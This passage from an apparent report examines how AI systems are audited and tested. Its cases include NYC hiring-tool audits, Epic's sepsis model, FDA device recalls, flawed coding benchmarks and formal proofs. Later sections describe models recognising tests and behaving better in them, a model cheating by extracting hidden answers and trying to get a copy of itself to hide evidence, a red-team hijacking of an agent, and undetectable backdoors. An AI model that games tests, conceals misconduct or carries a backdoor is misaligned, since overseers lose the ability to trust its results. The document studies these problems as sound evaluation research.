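Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios they could examine in this way might be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. The same applicants also cannot all be Black in one calculation and all Asian in the next. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both figures indicate how often an audit cannot settle whether a tool is biased, not how many tools are biased.

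Auditors could narrow the range without asking anyone's race by reporting how many of the applicants of unknown race the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. In the example, if the tool selected 20 of those 50 applicants and rejected 30, the lowest possible ratio would be about 0.68 (40 in 130, divided by 0.45), which assumes that only the 30 rejected were Black. The highest would be about 1.11 (60 in 120, divided by 0.45), which assumes that only the 20 selected were Black.

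### Null compliance

For the study by Wright and colleagues, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Wright and colleagues argue that nobody outside the companies can know whether the employers without a report, about 95% of the total, were breaking the law.

The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two hospitals could buy the same program, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Each hospital decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the program.

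Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* when an outsider finds no audit but cannot tell whether the employer needed one. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may also still be looking for an auditor, or may have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private.

Many employers seem to have taken the narrow reading. They commonly argue that their tool falls outside the law because it does not entirely replace human judgment, according to Ben Fichter, whose firm ConductorAI has audited tools for dozens of vendors (reported by the state's society of accountants, NYSSCPA, 2024). Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law.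 It is unclear whether this helped applicants, since the law requires no audit of human recruiters.

Null compliance also makes the published ratios hard to interpret. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. (This is consistent with the low ratios in 53% of Gerchick's audits, because one audit contains many ratios.) Most hiring tools may treat groups fairly evenly, but employers with bad results also have the strongest reason to decide that the law does not apply to them. A penalty of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues note that a discrimination case can cost much more. The published audits therefore probably show better results than audits of all hiring tools would, though nobody can say by how much.

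### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. The agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had mostly waited for complaints and received very few.

One reason was that complaints often failed to reach the agency enforcing the law. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, and operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One operator told a caller to take the complaint to the employer. Even with a working helpline, complaints would probably be rare, because applicants seldom know that a program rejected them or whether the law covers it.

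The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

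As in Gujarat, the comparison is useful because both bodies examined the same companies. But nobody has tested the 17 potential violations in a hearing, so the true number could be lower. The 32 companies came from lists by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union of companies that had published audits. Neither review covered the many employers that had published nothing, and there could be more violations among them.

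The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to direct complaints properly, consult technical experts, check that employers renew their audits each year, and interview companies and watch their tools in use. The fullest account of its response is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

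It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals matter more than the promises because an employer that publishes a flawed audit now faces closer scrutiny, while one that publishes no audit faces no more risk of enforcement than before unless someone complains.

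The department has become more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official. The law firm WilmerHale's warning to companies, *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), describes plans for 71 more staff and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In September the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. It has warned companies about algorithms that harm workers, and in October it proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability under consumer protection law by blaming their technology. WilmerHale cites Local Law 144 as one of the laws the department enforces, but the cases it describes fall under other laws. Employers have reason to expect more enforcement, but by late November the department had not visibly extended it to hiring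 tools.

### Faults of design and faults of enforcement

One way to tell faults in the law from faults in its enforcement is to imagine that the department enforced the present law perfectly. Any problems that remained would come from the law itself.

| Problem | Source | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| No employer has to act on a low ratio | Design | A limit, or a duty to investigate low ratios |
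| Employers decide whether the law covers them | Design | A duty to register hiring tools with the city |
| Scores compared at the median | Design | Ratios at the employer's own cut-off |
| Random scores used as test data | Design | Rules on what test data must represent |
| Applicants of unknown race or sex left out | Design | A range for each ratio, and the selection rate of unknown applicants |
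| Required dates missing from reports | Enforcement | Penalties for incomplete reports |
| Misdirected complaints | Enforcement | Trained helpline staff |
| Problems missed in published audits | Enforcement | Technical experts and a standard procedure |

Null compliance belongs partly in both categories. Wright and colleagues write that the law does not let the department investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that it may do so and rarely does. If the Comptroller is right, the department could already ask the largest employers which tools they use and how. It would still have to argue with each employer about whether a recruiter or a score had more influence on a decision.

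The faults in the audits' design are more serious than those in enforcement. Perfect enforcement would produce many more audits, but they would still compare applicants at the wrong cut-off and leave out people whose race nobody recorded.

Adding a pass mark on its own might make matters worse. If a ratio below 0.8 made a tool illegal, employers would have more reason to claim that the law doesn't cover them, and auditors would have more reason to choose whichever data put the ratio just above 0.8. A tool could also fail by chance, because in a group of ten applicants one more rejection lowers the selection rate by ten percentage points. The city would do better to require registration and sound measurements first, and then make employers explain low ratios.

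Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has instead prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use AI in employment decisions (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). A rejected applicant can cite this clear rule, but she may struggle to prove a violation without the kind of figures that New York requires auditors to produce.

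### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids some of New York's mistakes. Its audit rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. The European Commission decides which services qualify, so companies cannot exempt themselves. Amazon and Zalando challenged their inclusion in court and lost at first instance in 2025. The Commission also publishes the names of the services that qualify, so anyone can see if a listed company has not published an audit.

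Under Article 37, each company must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors assess whether the company handles reports of illegal content properly, discloses who paid for advertisements, and identifies and reduces "systemic risks", such as harm to children or to elections. They have a right of access to the company's data and premises. The company chooses the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

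Large accounting firms did much of the first round of audits, and the reports appeared in late 2024. EY audited Meta and Google, and KPMG audited TikTok. X, formerly Twitter, used FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia used Holistic AI, a specialist firm that had also produced a fifth of the New York reports in Gerchick's sample.

For each duty, an auditor's conclusion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Several platforms received negative opinions in the first round, so auditors were evidently willing to criticize the companies paying them. But the overall opinion is crude, because a company that neglected one minor duty gets the same opinion as one that neglected ten important ones. Readers need to look at the conclusion for each duty, and at any duties for which the auditor explains that it could not reach a conclusion.

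Europe's standards are also less precise than the ratio New York's auditors calculate. Companies must reduce systemic risks through "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, and two competent auditors could disagree about whether a video app's protections for teenagers meet that description. However, Europe's auditors are assessing the right thing, which New York's formula often fails to measure.

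A negative opinion has consequences that a low impact ratio in New York does not have. Within a month of receiving the auditor's recommendations, the company must report how it will carry them out or justify not doing so. The Commission can also investigate the company and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

In December 2025 the European Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million on X, over misleading "verified" badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to outside researchers. The Commission had opened that investigation in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports appeared. The fine is good evidence that a regulator with its own investigators can find violations, but it is little help in judging whether the auditors would have found them.

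## Whether passing an outside test predicts performance in use

A New York auditor who calculates perfect impact ratios from randomly generated scores learns nothing about the hiring tool. Honest and competent examiners can also pass other AI systems that later fail the people who rely on them.

Suppose a testing body certifies the triage assistant after comparing its proposals with the decisions of senior nurses. The certificate could mislead the hospital in three ways. The test may measure the wrong thing, since an assistant that always agrees with the nurses would pass but still miss the heart attacks they miss. Conditions in use may differ from those in the test, for instance if the hospital's patients are older. The assistant may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it does on the ward.

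### A sepsis warning that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells software for electronic medical records, released a tool that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

Epic measured the tool's accuracy by the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83.

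Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the tool on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. They also counted the results when the tool raised an alert at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommends. Some figures in the table were calculated from theirs by subtraction.

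| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The tool raised an alert in 33% of stays with sepsis and 17% of stays without it, so the likelihood ratio of an alert was about 1.9. An alert raised the chance of sepsis from 7% to only 12%.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, who led the study, as saying that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis but defined sepsis differently. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The tool also used antibiotics as one of its predictors, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected an infection, which does not help those doctors.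 Singh's team ignored any alert that came after a clinician had intervened.

A later study supports this explanation. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the tool could not tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones before they received treatment.

Epic disputed the 2021 results, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first. It also pointed to 183 patients whom the tool would probably have caught and doctors might have missed. The complaint about the threshold is weak, because a higher one would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases, and the AUROC takes every possible threshold into account. The argument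 about tuning is better, because the tool's accuracy did depend on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the tool did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from outside tests that range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

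### The same tool in four health systems

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. Its AUROCs were 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which ran silently in the background. Epic's own tests of the second version at three sites had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were a good guide to the outside results.

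Hospitals still could not assume that the tool would work equally well everywhere. The researchers set each health system's threshold so that the tool caught 60% of the sepsis cases it scored, then compared the results.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
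| Patients without sepsis whom the tool flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Sepsis cases without a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

An alert had a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 at Michigan (a sensitivity of 60% divided by a false positive rate of 17%) and about 15 at MetroHealth. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

The last row concerns patients who had sepsis within an hour of arrival, before the laboratory had returned a blood count. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores at that stage, so the researchers left these patients out. At Michigan, 30 of every 100 sepsis patients were in this group. Catching 60% of the other 70 means catching 42 of the original 100, which a manager could not learn from the AUROC alone.

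Even this careful study counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so it left out untreated cases. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained the second version on the same definition of sepsis, which may have inflated the result. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that make the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was probably small in their 2026 study, because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched versions.

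The triage hospital could avoid that last problem with a silent trial. For several months the assistant would score every arriving patient without showing the scores to anyone, and the managers would then compare the scores with the patients' final diagnoses. This would test the assistant on the hospital's own patients without influencing the nurses. The four health systems could not run a silent trial of the second version because they already depended on sepsis alerts.

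As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, years after outside researchers had shown its faults and Epic had released a better one.

### Recalls of cleared devices

One tool's results cannot show how well official clearance predicts performance in general. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI medical devices through a route called 510(k). According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), the maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but does not have to show that it helps patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found reports of clinical studies for only half of the AI devices on the FDA's list, and 2% of those studies were randomised trials.

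In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 cleared devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of which involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for all devices cleared by this route. After adjusting for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period, the researchers estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

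A newer study found a weaker link. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled.

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None done | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

These differences shrank when the researchers accounted for other features of the devices. For a typical device, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall in the first year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, with widely overlapping ranges of uncertainty. Whether the software came with its own hardware mattered more. Makers recalled 12.1% of the combined devices but only 2.1% of the standalone programs, perhaps because hardware can break for reasons unrelated to AI.

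Before adjustment, about 57% of the devices that were not recalled had a reported study, compared with 30% of those that were. A reported study is therefore modest evidence that a device will not be recalled, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. The adjusted estimates suggest that the study itself accounts for only part of this difference.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure, because they reflect only faults that somebody has noticed. Even so, both studies suggest that some faults are found only once devices are cleared and in use. Ren and colleagues found that the problems reported most often for recalled devices concerned how people used them. A test of the software alone would probably miss such problems.

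### Coding tests with faulty answers

Programming should be easier to test than medicine, because a computer can run the code and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of AI programmers, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The AI model receives a description of a fault and has to correct the code. It succeeds if the corrected code passes automated checks that the model cannot see.

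OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by paying engineers to remove bad problems from an earlier version. In February 2026 it published an audit of the test, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the checks were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the checks required features that were not in the description.

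Such flaws make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found one that makes them look better. The problems and their solutions are public, so developers may include them in training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model that guesses a function name the problem doesn't mention has probably seen the answer, so solving such a problem is evidence of memory rather than skill.

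OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public problems, and OpenAI had AI agents and engineers examine them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the agents' review, in which a researcher made the final judgment, found 200 broken problems (27.4% of the 731), while the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

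By then the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so reaching 80% would mean also passing about a third of the broken ones. Some broken problems have checks so weak that incomplete work passes. Cheating may explain other passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

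Outsiders could have found the flaws without OpenAI's help. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of the whole set by one person, who judged 15% to 24% of the problems unsolvable and reported this to the test's maintainers but got no reply.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

OpenAI's first audit covered problems that its model often failed, so it was more likely to find checks that reject good code than checks that accept bad code. METR looked for the second kind by asking whether software project maintainers would accept solutions that had passed.

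In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automated checks on 38% of its tasks. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand and judged that none was ready to use without changes.

That was a small sample, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI solutions without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that their projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of these.

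METR divided each model's approval rate by that 68% to allow for the maintainers' strictness, so a 34% approval rate would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rates were about 24 percentage points below their automated scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected solutions were only untidy, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the original fault.

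METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many rejections, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Even so, a company that took a score of 60% to mean that 60% of the code was usable would have overestimated how much it could use.

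Psychologists say a test has *construct validity* if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 tests of language models from leading research conferences. Many were presented as measures of broad qualities, such as reasoning or safety, whose definitions researchers dispute. Only 16% included a statistical check of whether differences between models could be due to chance. The other 84% may still be useful, but buyers should ask what evidence there is that a test's score predicts performance on the work they need done.

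### Models that recognise a test

Until 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected when a laboratory emissions test was running and reduced pollution until it ended. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers had planned the deception, but an AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

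Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. A model may recognise a test from an invented company name, an unusually neat moral dilemma or a password left in plain sight. Models learn from text that includes many descriptions of AI tests, and further training may reward caution in situations that resemble those tests.

A test can be much less informative if the model detects that it is being tested. Suppose an unreliable model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it does not identify as tests. An examiner who tries 100 such situations has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the model detects nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, its rate of misbehaviour in tests falls to 0.5% and the examiner's chance of seeing a failure falls to 39%. A model that never misbehaves would then be only about 1.7 times as likely as this one to produce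 a clean result.

Models can already recognise many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUROC of 0.83, well above chance but below people's 0.92.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against *covert actions*, such as hiding relevant information from the user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if it believed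 it was in a test and more if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

Developers have reported the same difficulty in the system cards they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) says the model voiced suspicion of a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. Its card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that Apollo found no serious misconduct in preliminary tests but declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo thought it could learn little without much more work because the model had so often mentioned that it was being tested.

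Counting such remarks probably underestimates how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise one without mentioning it. A silent trial would give the triage assistant fewer signs that it was being tested, because its inputs would be real patients' records in the usual format. This makes a silent trial a good check on a narrow tool, but nobody can safely run a similar trial to see whether a frontier model would help with a real cyberattack.

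### Three estimates for one model

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. In METR's June 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

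METR had to decide what to do with the attempts in which it caught the model cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting a stolen answer as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to work the answer out. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving out those attempts removed all the data from several of the longest and most informative tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so even its rank depends on how the stolen answers are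 treated.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the outside evaluator's conclusion depended partly on trusting the developer.

METR also found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect worse. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since it could have learned to avoid detection. In one incident that OpenAI reported, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR says that tests before release cannot show whether a model has become better behaved or better at hiding misbehaviour, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

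This reasoning is sensible, but it means that both good and bad behaviour in tests can be grounds for concern. The developer can look for evidence that would differ between a model that behaves well in general and one that does so only in tests, such as records of what the model does in daily work inside the company.

### Faults that outside testers found

Outside testing has also led to improvements. Epic's second sepsis model corrected several faults that outside researchers had criticised in the first, and it outperformed the first at all four health systems in the 2026 study. METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but in trying to do so it established that the model cheats, which a customer would want to know before giving it access to valuable code.

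In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The testers combined two security weaknesses with a trick that took over the agent. Their attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

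The test did not need to resemble ordinary use to succeed. The testers had shown that an attack was possible, and one working attack is enough to prove a product insecure. Finding no working attack would have proved much less, since they could not have tried every attack.

Two teams working separately can estimate how many faults they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 faults in the triage assistant, the other finds 10, and six faults are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 12. If it also found half of all the faults, there are about 20 in total. The teams found 16 between them, so they missed about four. The true number is probably higher, because faults that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other too.

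## How much can be proved or observed about a model

Two teams of testers can estimate how many faults they have both missed. A proof would rule out faults in the cases it covers, so its value depends on which cases those are and what the proof assumes.

### What to write down

Nobody can give the hospital's managers a proof that the triage assistant never harms a patient, because "harm to a patient" has no agreed formal definition. An engineer could replace it with something measurable, such as a rule that no heart-attack patient waits more than ten minutes. But an assistant could obey that rule by sending every heart-attack patient ahead of a child with meningitis, and the child might die even though the proof was valid. The engineer can add a limit for meningitis, but then has to do the same for every other dangerous illness.

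In 2024 Andrew Dickson made the more general objection that proofs are about symbols, and apply to a real machine only as far as the symbols describe it. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check part of the landing computer's design, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed an approach that they hoped could, among other things, bound the risk that a machine for making DNA would produce something harmful. Dickson criticised the proposal the same year, arguing that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes.

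Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers that the world model has to be correct but not exact. It can be a *sound overapproximation*, which allows for everything that could happen and perhaps some things that could not. To rule out infection, researchers could compare each protein in the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the DNA if any pair might let the virus in. They would not need to predict how ill anyone would become. Ammann accepts that this would also reject some useful gene therapies.

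This kind of caution can make a guarantee impossible to prove. Suppose the hospital has three doctors, who each spend 15 minutes on a patient. If the world model allows for only a few urgent arrivals an hour, an engineer may be able to prove that no urgent patient waits long. If it also allows for a coach crash that brings in 40 people at once, the last of them will wait more than three hours, whatever order the assistant puts them in.

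Critics doubt that a model of anything complicated can be both sound and informative. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that produced the first draft of the proposal, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biological proofs would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In a comment on Ammann's reply, he adds that advocates cite narrow, well-understood settings to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important.

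Ammann partly agrees. She does not think the approach suits chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety, and she recommends it for jobs such as managing electrical grids and supply chains. In such settings, engineers can list the states the system must avoid instead of defining harm. They can also prove the weaker claim that a simple backup could always take over in time. In the emergency department, the backup would be triage by the nurses, and the proof would have to show that the assistant never lets the queue get into a state the nurses could not recover from. Ammann also points out that most other approaches to AI safety have the same gap between what people want and what they specify. Outsiders can at least read a written specification and object to it.

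Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, says critics misread the DNA example. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. That seems much more achievable, but it leaves the board to answer the hard question of which sequences are safe.

Dickson is right that nobody should expect a proof of "never harms a patient", and Ammann does not promise one. They disagree about how many valuable jobs are narrow enough for a useful specification. The rule described earlier for patients with chest pain and very low blood pressure is a good candidate for one, but the assistant as a whole is too broad.

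### Faults around the proof

Even with a good specification, a proof depends on assumptions about the surrounding software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues searched for faults in three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A *distributed system* is a group of computers that work together, often by keeping copies of the same data, and they need a protocol to keep those copies consistent when a machine crashes or a message is lost.

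The researchers read the code, ran tests and compared the systems with one another. They found 16 faults.

| Where the fault lay | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program as proved |
| Code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
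| The proved protocols | 0 | |

Chapar shows how a system can fail despite a correct proof if the proof rests on a false assumption. Its protocol assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A single lost message could prevent everyone connected to one server from ever seeing an update. If a hospital kept its records on such a system, a doctor on one ward might never see a penicillin allergy recorded on another.

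The proofs did prevent many faults in the protocols. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol faults, but found none. When they examined known faults in mature, unverified systems, they found many in the protocols. The faults in the verified systems were in components that typically amounted to only a few hundred lines of code, so developers know where to concentrate their testing. The researchers' testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 faults automatically.

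Three prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers cannot know how many faults they missed. They also excluded faults in operating systems and hardware. Still, the result suggests that if the hospital buys a proved rule for urgent patients, it should check what the proof assumes about the rule's inputs. The proof may assume that every blood pressure reading is genuine. If a loose cuff sends the number 999 instead of an error message, the rule will treat a patient in shock as someone with high blood pressure.

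### Thompson's compiler

Verified systems also depend on tools that may contain faults. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the 2017 paper, lists these tools, the operating system and the specification among the unverified parts. The faults in the table were accidental, but someone could also tamper with a tool.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984. His target was the *compiler*, the program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run. The attack has three steps:

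1. The attacker changes the compiler so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. The password program's source code remains clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code will see the trick.
2. The attacker adds a second trick. Whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself, it inserts both tricks into the result.
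3. The attacker translates this compiler once and then deletes both tricks from its source code. From then on, the tampered compiler puts them back each time someone uses it to build a new one.

An examiner can now read every line of source code for both programs and find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code unless they wrote all of it themselves, however carefully they inspect it.

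There are good answers for ordinary software. David A. Wheeler, a security researcher, proposed compiling the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then using the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler hasn't been tampered with, the final version should match it exactly. The test misses tampering only if the second compiler contains the same trick. The team behind seL4, the verified operating-system core, instead proved that the compiled program matches its source code, so their guarantee no longer depends on the compiler.

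AI models are harder to check in this way. A developer could show the hospital its training program and all its data, and both might be in order. But nobody writes a model's weights by hand or can read them as a programmer reads source code. Wheeler's comparison works only if the same process always gives exactly the same result. Training a large model usually does not, because random choices and tiny rounding differences change the outcome. Few customers could afford to repeat the training anyway.

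### Undetectable backdoors

A dishonest developer can exploit those random choices. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a developer can hide a *backdoor*, a mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to build a model for approving loans. The company could then sell applicants a service that adjusts the last digits of the requested amount so that the bank always approves the loan.

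In this theorem, a backdoor is *undetectable* if no algorithm that runs in a practical time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one much better than by guessing. The implications for an examiner depend on her access to the model.

| | Examiner with query access | Examiner with full access |
|---|---|---|
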